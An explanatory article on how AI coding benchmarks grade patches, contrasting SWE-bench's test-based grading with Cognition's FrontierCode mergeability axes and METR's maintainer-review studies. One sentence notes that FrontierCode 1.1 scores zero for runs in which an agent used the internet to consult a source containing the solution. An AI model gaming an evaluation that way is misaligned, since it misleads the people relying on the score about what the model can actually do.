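# How Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark grades whether AI-written code could be merged

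## How coding benchmarks grade by tests, and what FrontierCode adds

FrontierCode is a benchmark that gives AI coding agents a fixed set of programming tasks and grades the results in a fixed way. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it to measure whether the people in charge of a software project would accept an agent's code. Earlier benchmarks, of which SWE-bench is the best known, measure only whether the code passes a set of automated tests. FrontierCode uses such tests too, and adds several other checks.

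### How a change gets into a project

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which is a folder of files and the history of changes to them. Each saved state in that history is a commit. In an open-source project, anyone may read the repository and propose a change, usually on a site such as GitHub, but only a few people, called maintainers, can accept it. They remain responsible for the code they accept.

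A change to a software project often starts with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. Someone, possibly from outside the project, copies the code, edits it and submits a pull request (PR), which asks the maintainers to accept the change. The PR contains a patch, or diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. In code review, a maintainer reads the patch, asks for corrections, and then either merges it into the project or rejects it. The reviewer checks whether the change works, and also whether the next person will understand it, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it touches anything it should have left alone.

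Automated tests take over part of that work. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the project's code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose an address-book project, written in the language Python, contains this function for turning a name into initials:

```python
def initials(name):
    pieces = name.split(" ")
    return "".join(piece[0] for piece in pieces)
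```

The function cuts the name at every space and takes the first letter of each piece. The project has two tests for it: "Ada Lovelace" must give AL, and "Plato" must give P. Both pass. Then a user files an issue because the function crashes when a name has two spaces between the words. Cutting at both spaces leaves an empty piece between them, which has no first letter. A contributor opens a PR that replaces `split(" ")` with `split()`, which cuts at any stretch of blank space. The maintainer merges the PR, which also adds a third test for the name with two spaces.

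### Grading by tests: SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from merged PRs like this one. They collected about 90,000 PRs from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran each remaining PR's tests before and after applying the real fix, and discarded candidates that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

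The two runs also determine which tests are used for grading. Tests that fail without the fix and pass with it go on a list called FAIL_TO_PASS, which shows whether a patch repairs the bug. Tests that pass both times go on a list called PASS_TO_PASS, which shows whether a patch has broken something that used to work. In the address-book project, the two-space test is on FAIL_TO_PASS, and the tests for "Ada Lovelace" and "Plato" are on PASS_TO_PASS. The median SWE-bench task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

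An agent that attempts a task gets the text of the issue and the repository at the base commit, the state of the code just before the real fix went in. It sees neither the real fix nor the tests that came with it, as Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). The agent reads the code, edits it and hands in a patch. From there, in the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, a program does the grading:

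1. It resets the repository to the base commit and installs the project.
2. It adds the tests from the real PR.
3. It applies the agent's patch, with one attempt at an automatic repair if the patch does not fit the files.
4. It runs the test files that the real PR changed.
5. It looks up every test on the two lists. The task counts as resolved if all of them pass, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure.

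There is no partial credit within a task, and a model's result on the benchmark is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

Suppose two agents try to fix the `initials` bug. One leaves the splitting step unchanged but adds a step before it that replaces each double space with a single one. The other takes the first letters of the first and last pieces and ignores anything in between.

| Test | Base commit | Real fix | Agent that replaces double spaces | Agent that takes first and last piece |
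|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Lovelace" gives AL | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "Plato" gives P | pass | pass | pass | fail (gives PP) |
| "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces gives AL | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Taking the first and last piece fixes the crash in the issue, but "Plato" has only one piece, so the function now uses it twice and returns "PP". A PASS_TO_PASS test therefore fails, and the task counts as unresolved. The agent that replaces double spaces passes all three tests and gets full credit.

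### When the tests get it wrong

The patch should not have received credit. If the function receives a name with three spaces in a row, the replacement step turns them into two, and the function crashes as before. None of the tests contains three spaces, so the patch still passes. A bad patch that the grader accepts is called a false positive. Brand and Denain, who work with the research group Epoch AI, warn that such patches may inflate published scores. They also point out that the grader runs only the test files that the real PR changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the project without failing any PASS_TO_PASS test.

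The opposite error is a false negative, in which the grader rejects a good patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. A user filed an issue reporting that one function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it. The contributors decided to retire the setting, and their test passes only if the library warns users of this in one exact wording. The issue does not mention a warning, and the contributors settled on the wording in the PR discussion, which the agent cannot read. An agent that sensibly made `copy` work would therefore fail, as would one that guessed at a warning but phrased it differently.

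Cases like this were common enough that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. For it, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and any one of them could eliminate it by reporting a serious problem. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the benchmark consists of 500 of those that remained. OpenAI acknowledges that such a strict filter probably removed some sound tasks too.

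SWE-bench Verified changed which tasks agents face but not the grading rule. It mainly targeted false negatives. The developers rated each task on whether the issue text was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They had no separate rating for tests that were too easy to pass, and could only mention them in a free comment field. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

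SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a new collection of 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that required larger changes. Their reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. They also wanted code that models were less likely to have seen in training, so they used private code bought from startups, as well as public projects under copyleft licenses, which discourage companies from including the code in their own products.

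Pro still grades with FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests, but it handles one source of false negatives differently. A test can call a new function by the name the original contributor chose, which an agent has no way of guessing. Jimenez and colleagues tried to detect such tasks and dropped them. Deng and colleagues keep them and tell the agent the names the tests expect, along with a written list of requirements. This makes the grading fairer, but it also gives the agent far more guidance than an ordinary issue contains. Deng and colleagues note that the setting without the requirements might be interesting to study.

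### What FrontierCode adds

Better tests would have caught the three-space crash, but they would still pass a patch that handles all spacing correctly while reformatting ten unrelated files, adding no test, and splitting the name with a thirty-line loop instead of `split()`. SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro would all count that task as resolved, though many maintainers would send the patch back. The evaluation organization METR has found that maintainers often would not accept patches from models that score well on such benchmarks.

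In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition's announcement of the benchmark, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) state its question as "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" They recruited open-source maintainers to write the tasks and describe what a mergeable solution looks like in their own repositories. They divide mergeability into six axes, and the right-hand column applies each one to the `initials` bug.

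| Axis | What a good patch does | In the `initials` example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Solves the problem | Names with extra spaces give the right initials |
| Regression safety | Breaks nothing that worked before | "Plato" still gives P |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Passes the project's build, lint and style checks | The project's own tools report no errors or untidy formatting |
| Test correctness | Comes with tests that capture the desired behavior | The agent's new test fails on the old code |
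| Scope | Touches only what it needs to | The function and its tests change, and nothing else does |
| Code quality | Follows the project's conventions, has a sound design and is readable | The code uses `split()` instead of a long home-made loop |

Lint checks scan code for suspicious or untidy passages without running it. FAIL_TO_PASS tests correspond to behavioral correctness and PASS_TO_PASS tests to regression safety. FrontierCode's other four axes have no counterpart in SWE-bench. Test correctness is perhaps the clearest difference, because SWE-bench grades a patch with the original contributor's tests, so an agent gains nothing by writing good tests of its own.

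Cognition released version 1.0 on 8 June 2026, and version 1.1 followed within about a month. Cognition (2026) wrote on X on 30 June that it would adjust the benchmark, and Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) reported scores on version 1.1 in *SWE-1.7* on 8 July. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives a zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by consulting a source that contains the solution. Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it has tasks from more repositories, larger code changes and stricter criteria, but largely keeps the method of 1.0.

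Nearly all public information about how FrontierCode works comes from Cognition. The company said at launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks because they might end up in training data. It also sells a coding agent and trains its own coding models, including SWE-1.7 and SWE-2, which it ranks against competitors' models on FrontierCode.

A score on any of these benchmarks depends on the harness as well as the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, sometimes called a scaffold, which is the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. SWE-agent, a harness from the SWE-bench era, shows the model a file 100 lines at a time and checks its edits for errors as it makes them. The choice of harness can change scores substantially. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of a smaller SWE-bench set with one early harness and 28.3% with a later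 one. The SWE-bench website therefore separates its full leaderboard, which compares whole systems, from a "Bash Only" view meant for comparing the models themselves. On FrontierCode, models run in several different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, so a gap between two models' scores may be partly due to the harness. Epoch AI records the harness alongside each score for version 1.1.

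Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and while it acts. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that on the 100 tasks in the Main set of FrontierCode 1.1, the SWE-2 model took on average 53 steps per attempt at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. A step is one turn of reading, editing or running something, and more steps generally cost more money. For the launch, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort level it offers, averaged the five attempts, and published the result for whichever level scored highest. The published score therefore reflects the model's best setting, which may be slower and more expensive than the one a programmer uses day to day.

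## Evidence that code which passes tests is often not mergeable

In two METR studies, people reviewed AI-written patches that automated tests had already graded. In both, reviewers rejected many patches that had passed. The first was a small pilot in 2025. The second, from March 2026, used real maintainers and many more patches, and is the source of most of what is known about the gap between passing tests and being mergeable.

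### The 2025 forerunner

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js (a JavaScript library) and three from hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on them in a basic harness, and its patches passed the original contributors' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then picked one run per task at random, reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests for anything that would prevent a merge, and judged that none could be merged as is.

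Eleven of those 15 had failed the tests, so the comparison depends on the other four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting, lint or typing problems, two had other weaknesses in the code, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task.

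One of the stdlib-js tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats each emoji as one character, even when the computer stores it as several. The agent's function passed the tests, and METR judged that it did the same job as the human version. But the agent had written its own code for counting characters, although the project already had a function for that, and had added redundant checks on the inputs. The PR also had formatting problems and inadequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that the repairs would take 15 minutes.

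Four patches from one model are too few to support a percentage. The reviewers were also METR staff who had not written or maintained the code, and both projects have higher standards for contributions than many others do.

### Maintainers review 296 patches

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing framework pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and models pass the tests on those 95 about as often as on the full set.

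METR took patches from runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 from OpenAI. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only for a side check. In the main comparison, it assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that failed the tests.

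METR uploaded each patch as a PR to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the PR on GitHub much as they would any other. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any request for changes, and estimated how far along the patch was towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The study counts a request for changes as a rejection, but in a real project such a request often leads to a revised patch and then a merge.

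METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written PRs for the same issues, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers did not know which PRs were human-written, though METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed. Because the same issue came up several times with different patches, METR also checked whether the maintainers became harsher or more lenient with repetition, and found no sign of either.

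### Adjusting for noise in the reviews

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written PRs, even though all of them had already been merged into the project and pass SWE-bench's tests. A request for changes is therefore a noisy signal, and some patches that receive one are usable as they are. On average, the maintainers rated the human PRs about 90% of the way to mergeable.

METR treats 68% as the benchmark for good work and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test results need no adjustment because all the human PRs pass the tests.

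After the adjustment, the share of patches that pass the tests is on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Since the two gaps differ only by the division by 68%, it is possible to work back to the averages behind them:

| Average across the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
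|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
| Attempts that maintainers would merge | about 23% | about 33% |
| Gap reported by METR | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

Maintainers rejected roughly 60% of the patches that passed the tests, or a little over 40% after adjusting for noise. METR says "roughly half" would not be merged even after adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

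The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 PRs. Chance alone could move it by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. If the true figure were 80%, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 43% instead of 50%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human PRs, since that code is now part of their projects. If that made them more willing to accept those PRs, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

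Part of the gap may also reflect maintainers' personal taste. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". The adjustment deals with part of this, since the human PRs faced the same opinions. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human PRs met it. The models' scores on this standard were still only about half their test scores, so quibbles over the last few details cannot explain the whole gap.

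The gap varies between projects. According to METR, the adjusted gap is 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so there is no way to tell whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter maintainer.

METR also expresses the gap in time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means acceptance by a maintainer. These estimates are less reliable than the percentages, because SWE-bench Verified tasks do not vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate.

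### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" means that the patch does not fix the issue or has bugs. "Breaks other code" means that it damages unrelated code. "Code quality" means that the code is verbose or ignores the project's standards. Only this last reason concerns code that works, since in the first two the tests missed a fault in the patch, as they did with the double-space fix for `initials`.

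All three occurred. Ritter notes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. They more often rejected patches for faults in core functionality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such faults. Better tests could therefore catch some of the unmergeable patches, but catching the rest requires a way to judge the code itself.

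The mix of reasons changed from model to model, and the number of patches that passed the tests often gave a poor idea of what had changed:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests and went to review | What METR found in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more with faults in core functionality |
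| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted than for 3.7 Sonnet; many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Claude Opus 4 produced nine more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. Sonnet 4.5 produced only three more passing patches than Opus 4, although its code was noticeably better. GPT-5 and Opus 4 perform almost identically on the tests. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 minutes and Opus 4's is about 4 when measured by maintainers' decisions, though differences that small may not mean much.

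### Is the gap growing?

METR also examined whether test scores are rising faster than acceptance by maintainers. After adjustment, the acceptance rate rose more slowly than test scores by 9.6 percentage points per year, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, and METR calls it weak evidence. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1 and is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the trend is reversed.

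The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The author fitted several lines to the five acceptance rates, each time leaving out one model and checking how well the line predicted that model's rate. A flat line had the smallest squared error, 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a gentle upward slope.

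Five data points are too few to distinguish no progress from steady progress. A flat line has fewer parameters to estimate than a sloping one, so it tends to do well in such a comparison when data are scarce, even if there is a real slope. People who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that the sample mixes flagship models with mid-range ones, and that it stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear improvement.

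### How far the result carries

The study's most obvious limit is the age of its models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by the time Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026, it was testing Claude Opus 4.8. Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects gaps of this kind to close fast. He argues, as The Decoder reports, that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall does not last long. Two METR findings offer some indirect support, though neither measures how many patches a maintainer would merge. METR had found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, and it suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions makes this a little less surprising. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that more recent models appear to speed developers up materially, though METR no longer considers the method behind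 that finding reliable.

The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. But the study does show that a SWE-bench Verified score of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues on its own.

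The reviews also differed from ordinary ones because maintainers couldn't see the results of continuous integration, the tests and lint checks that projects normally run automatically on every PR. METR couldn't run these checks on old versions of the code, so it just told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. This could have made maintainers more or less likely to approve a patch. They might miss an error that a lint check would have caught, or hesitate over a patch they would have accepted after seeing every check pass.

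METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. This favored the AI patches. In the 2025 study, all four patches that passed the project's tests lacked adequate tests of their own, so maintainers who required such tests would probably have rejected more patches.

The last weakness is the assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR's side check supports this assumption. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and the tests rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a much worse result. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. If maintainers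 would have accepted some of the patches that failed such tests, the 24.2-point gap is too wide. This would not affect the finding that maintainers reject roughly half of the patches that pass, since it does not involve the failing patches.

### Whose finding it is

Three months before FrontierCode came out, METR found that maintainers would not merge "roughly half" of the SWE-bench patches that passed the tests. For all outputs, including those that failed, the share is about two-thirds after the adjustment. Headlines about FrontierCode's release credited the benchmark with METR's finding and gave the figure as over half of SWE-bench outputs.

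Lu and colleagues cite METR's experiments as one reason for building FrontierCode but report no such figure of their own. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that says it was involved in FrontierCode, also credits METR. Cognition examined other benchmarks for grading errors, including flawed tests in SWE-Bench Pro, but did not ask maintainers to review SWE-bench patches.

### From reasons for rejection to FrontierCode's axes

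METR's two studies sorted problems slightly differently. Together, their categories correspond fairly well to the six axes into which Cognition divides mergeability:

| Problem that METR recorded | Study | Closest FrontierCode axis |
|---|---|---|
| Does not fix the issue, or has bugs | Both | Behavioral correctness |
| Breaks other code | 2026 | Regression safety |
| Formatting, lint or typing problems | 2025 | Mechanical cleanliness |
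| Inadequate tests | 2025 (waived in 2026) | Test correctness |
| Verbose or hard-to-maintain code | Both | Code quality |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 2025 | No axis of its own; code quality, where the project's conventions call for it |

Scope is the axis with the least support from METR's work. Neither study had a category for patches that change too much without breaking anything. A maintainer who objected to such a patch in the 2026 study would probably have recorded the objection under code quality.

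METR and FrontierCode also weigh code quality differently. METR's maintainers requested changes to some working patches because of code quality alone. In FrontierCode, the maintainer who writes a task decides which problems would stop a merge and which would only lower the score. Lu and colleagues give style, type safety and readability as examples of the latter.

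## Where the tasks come from and what the agent is told

Maintainers picked FrontierCode's tasks by hand and wrote the instructions. METR, by contrast, had maintainers review patches for issues that SWE-bench had collected with a program.

### How maintainers made the tasks

Version 1.0 has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers built them and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Lu and colleagues. That is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

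The contributors include maintainers of Celery (which runs background jobs for Python programs), Budibase (a tool for building internal business apps), uppy (a file uploader) and Mattermost (team chat software). Each project has 28,000 to 37,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks from users. At least one task comes from jsonschema, a smaller C++ tool for working with descriptions of data formats. Lu and colleagues do not list all 36 repositories, but they call them "flagship" projects. A small project with looser standards might merge code that these maintainers would send back.

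SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro turn single PRs into tasks. FrontierCode's maintainers drew on chains of several PRs and on freeform requests. Suppose the address-book project had repaired `initials` in two steps. The first PR replaced double spaces with single ones, and a second PR switched to `split()` after a user reported a crash on three spaces. SWE-bench's method could turn the first PR into a task with tests that accept the incomplete repair. A maintainer who knows the history can set the whole repair as one task. A freeform request need not match any merged PR. Lu and colleagues do not say how many tasks there are of each kind.

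Picking tasks by hand also has drawbacks. SWE-bench's program applied the same rules to every PR it found, whereas FrontierCode's maintainers looked for realistic, varied and challenging tasks, so the tasks are not a random sample of a project's work. Outsiders also cannot check what the maintainers passed over. If 20-odd maintainers covered 36 repositories, many repositories probably had only one person setting the standard. In those cases, as with METR's single pytest reviewer, outsiders cannot tell the project's standard from one maintainer's taste.

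### Extended, Main and Diamond

Cognition reports version 1.0 results on three sets of tasks, each contained in the next. Diamond is the 50 hardest tasks, Main is the 100 hardest, and Extended is all 150. Because the sets overlap, readers can estimate how a model did on the tasks that each larger set adds. The table gives these estimates for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-source one.

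| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (hardest 50) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main (hardest 100) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended (all 150) | 51.8% | 37% |
| The 50 tasks in Main but not in Diamond | about 55% | about 28% |
| The 50 tasks in Extended but not in Main | about 87% | about 79% |

The last two rows are approximate, partly because a model's best reasoning effort may differ from one set to another. Still, both models do well on the easiest third of the tasks and badly on the hardest third, and the gap between them is largest in the middle third.

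Cognition selected the Diamond tasks because they are hard, so Opus 4.8's score of 13.4% does not mean that maintainers would merge about one in eight of its patches. The hard tasks leave room for better models to show improvement, which the easiest 50 tasks no longer do.

Lu and colleagues do not explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they ranked them by how well certain models did, some tasks will be in Diamond because those models happened to fail them. Those models would then score a little lower on Diamond than equally good models that were not used in the ranking.

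Comparing scores from different sets can also greatly exaggerate progress. At launch, Cognition's headline score was the 13.4% on Diamond. For version 1.1, Epoch AI charts the score on Main, and Cognition announced its SWE-2 model in September with a score of 50.0% on that set. Opus 4.8's 34.3% on Main is a fairer starting point than the Diamond score, though it comes from the earlier version of the benchmark.

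### What a prompt contains

A FrontierCode prompt consists of a task description and a set of guidelines on the project's testing, lint and style practices. Lu and colleagues kept the description short and worded it the way a person would make the request. The guidelines are like those that many projects keep in an AGENTS.md file for coding agents.

In the launch post's example, from jsonschema, the description asks for a new function that prints warnings, and the guidelines are longer than the request. They tell the agent to add or edit tests unless an existing test clearly covers the change. They also specify the testing tool, the file in which new tests must be registered, and the command that formats and checks the code. The style guidelines cover only which commit to start from and how to branch from it, so the agent has to learn the project's usual coding style by reading its code.

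FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues based SWE-Bench Pro's written requirements on the unit tests that grade the patch, so an agent that follows the requirements closely should pass. Cognition instead kept its requests short, so the grader has to handle solutions that take different forms.

FrontierCode also covers three times as many programming languages as SWE-Bench Pro. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has tasks in four languages (Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript), according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By that count, FrontierCode would have about a dozen.

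### Why the prompts leave things out

Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and that most coding benchmarks test this skill. In its experience with Devin, people still have to step in because models misjudge what the user wants or ignore unwritten constraints. These often include reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions, and writing tests that would catch a bug. If a prompt spelled all this out, the benchmark would no longer test whether the agent could work it out alone.

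Cognition's example of a full specification comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. The task, `vf2-speedup-networkx`, concerns NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The agent must build a much faster replacement for the part that checks whether two networks have the same structure. The prompt lists the kinds of network the replacement must handle and the features it can leave out, and it covers details such as Python treating the number 1 and the value `True` as equal. It also describes the hidden grader, which first compares the agent's results with NetworkX's and then requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times faster on networks of 300 nodes.

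The passage Cognition quotes from this task specifies the result in detail but leaves the agent to work out how to make the code 5,000 times faster. For that passage at least, Cognition overstates when it writes that the task fully specifies the approach and style. The task is difficult because of the engineering, and the agent hardly has to guess what anyone wants. Cognition recommends Terminal-Bench for measuring "pure model intelligence".

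Applied to the `initials` bug, the different kinds of prompt might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | What the agent would read |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The user's issue: `initials` crashes on "Ada Lovelace" when there are two spaces between the words |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The problem, plus requirements such as "treat any stretch of blank space as one separator" and "return one letter for a one-word name" |
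| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The exact result for every kind of name, the cases the agent can ignore, and an outline of the hidden tests |
| FrontierCode | "Initials should work however a name is spaced", plus the project's rules on adding tests and formatting code |

Some models score much higher on FrontierCode than on Terminal-Bench. Cognition reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 53.3% and SWE-2 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% and SWE-2 only 27.3%. Cognition's training alone doesn't seem to explain SWE-2's gap, since Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition developed SWE-2, has a similar one, scoring 44.2% on FrontierCode and 21.5% on Terminal-Bench.

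The scores do not show that the prompts cause the difference. FrontierCode 2.0 also leaves requirements unstated, but its tasks are larger and its criteria are stricter. GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8% on it and SWE-2 scores 23.9%. That gap is closer to the one on Terminal-Bench, so the near-tie on version 1.1 may have had more to do with how hard its tasks are than with how its prompts are written.

### Short prompts with larger patches: DeepSWE

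DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, also uses brief prompts but asks for much larger changes. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE's solutions have around 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five languages, according to Epoch AI. The tasks were written from scratch, and the solutions were never submitted to the projects. DeepSWE's graders check what the code does, so a patch that works but ignores the project's conventions can still pass.

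Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode is harder for agents than DeepSWE, even though its patches are smaller, because they raised the difficulty through quality standards. In *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passes 59% of attempts at its best setting, while on FrontierCode it scores 34.3% on the Main set and 51.8% on Extended. For this model, then, much of the extra difficulty comes from leaving out the easier tasks. The scores are not directly comparable, since FrontierCode deducts points for minor faults in a patch that passes and DeepSWE does not.

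The order of the models is better evidence that the two benchmarks reward different things. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE by 67% to 59%, though the margins of error are 6 and 2 points. On FrontierCode Diamond, Opus 4.8 leads by 13.4% to 6.3%. METR had likewise found that the older GPT-5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4 on tests but was weaker on code quality.

### Can a short prompt be fair?

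A short prompt can have more than one reasonable reading, and the criteria may reward only one of them. Suppose the request mentions only `initials`, but the address book has a second function, `sort_name`, that also cuts names at every single space. One agent leaves `sort_name` alone because nobody asked to change it. Another fixes both functions because the same names would cause trouble in both. The first agent shows the restraint that FrontierCode's scope axis calls for. The second shows what Cognition calls thoroughness in its post on version 2.0, which gives fixing the same bug in neighboring code as an example.

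Lu and colleagues say that the agent gets "the same context as a human contributor" and should be able to infer what the maintainer wants. They also count a test as a benchmark error if it requires behavior that appears in neither the instructions nor the codebase. By that rule, a criterion is fair if a careful reader could have predicted it from the prompt and the code.

This answer works well for anything visible in the code, such as a helper function that the rest of the project uses, but less well for preferences that the maintainer has mostly left unstated. A human contributor who is unsure about `sort_name` can ask in the issue thread, or submit a patch and revise it after review, while a FrontierCode agent works alone and submits one patch. Even people with all the usual context don't always satisfy a maintainer on the first attempt. METR's reviewers asked for changes to about a third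 of the human-written PRs they saw.

One way to settle the matter would be to give the same prompts to experienced programmers and see how many pass. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but Lu and colleagues do not report the researchers' scores.

### Reference solutions that differ from the merged PR

Cognition reports that FrontierCode's reference solution differs from the project's own pull request in 60% of version 1.0 tasks and 80% of version 2.0 tasks. SWE-bench, by contrast, uses the patch that the project merged as its reference solution.

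Cognition attributes the higher figure to stricter audits, in which people and AI agents reviewed the prompts, reference solutions and criteria. They often found that the project's code mishandled some unusual case. In one audit, an agent found a security hole in code that a project had already merged. A person confirmed it, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Cognition does not explain the 60% for version 1.0. Some of it may come from how the maintainers chose tasks, because a task built from several PRs has no single PR to match.

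Correcting the reference solution makes the grading more accurate, since a benchmark that treats a buggy patch as the right answer may penalize an agent for avoiding the bug. It also makes memorization less useful, because an agent that reproduces the original PR from its training data may reproduce the flaw too. But it moves the benchmark away from what maintainers did, since they accepted the original PRs with their flaws, and some of those PRs might now fail FrontierCode's criteria. Cognition has not published how many would fail or how large the corrections are, though some may be only a line or two.

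### Who can see the tasks

Cognition kept the tasks private at launch, with no plans to publish them, but offered to let all model developers use the evaluation. Within days, however, a reader on the forum Hacker News asked whether there were plans to make the tasks public, and one of the benchmark's outside contributors replied "yep".

The full set has not come out since. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes the 132 tasks of FrontierCode 2.0 as "not publicly released" in the current version of its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, dated November 2026. The public can see only a small sample. The launch post contains the jsonschema task with its complete prompt, along with several models' patches and the graded criteria for each. It also shows FrontierCode prompts next to prompts from other benchmarks.

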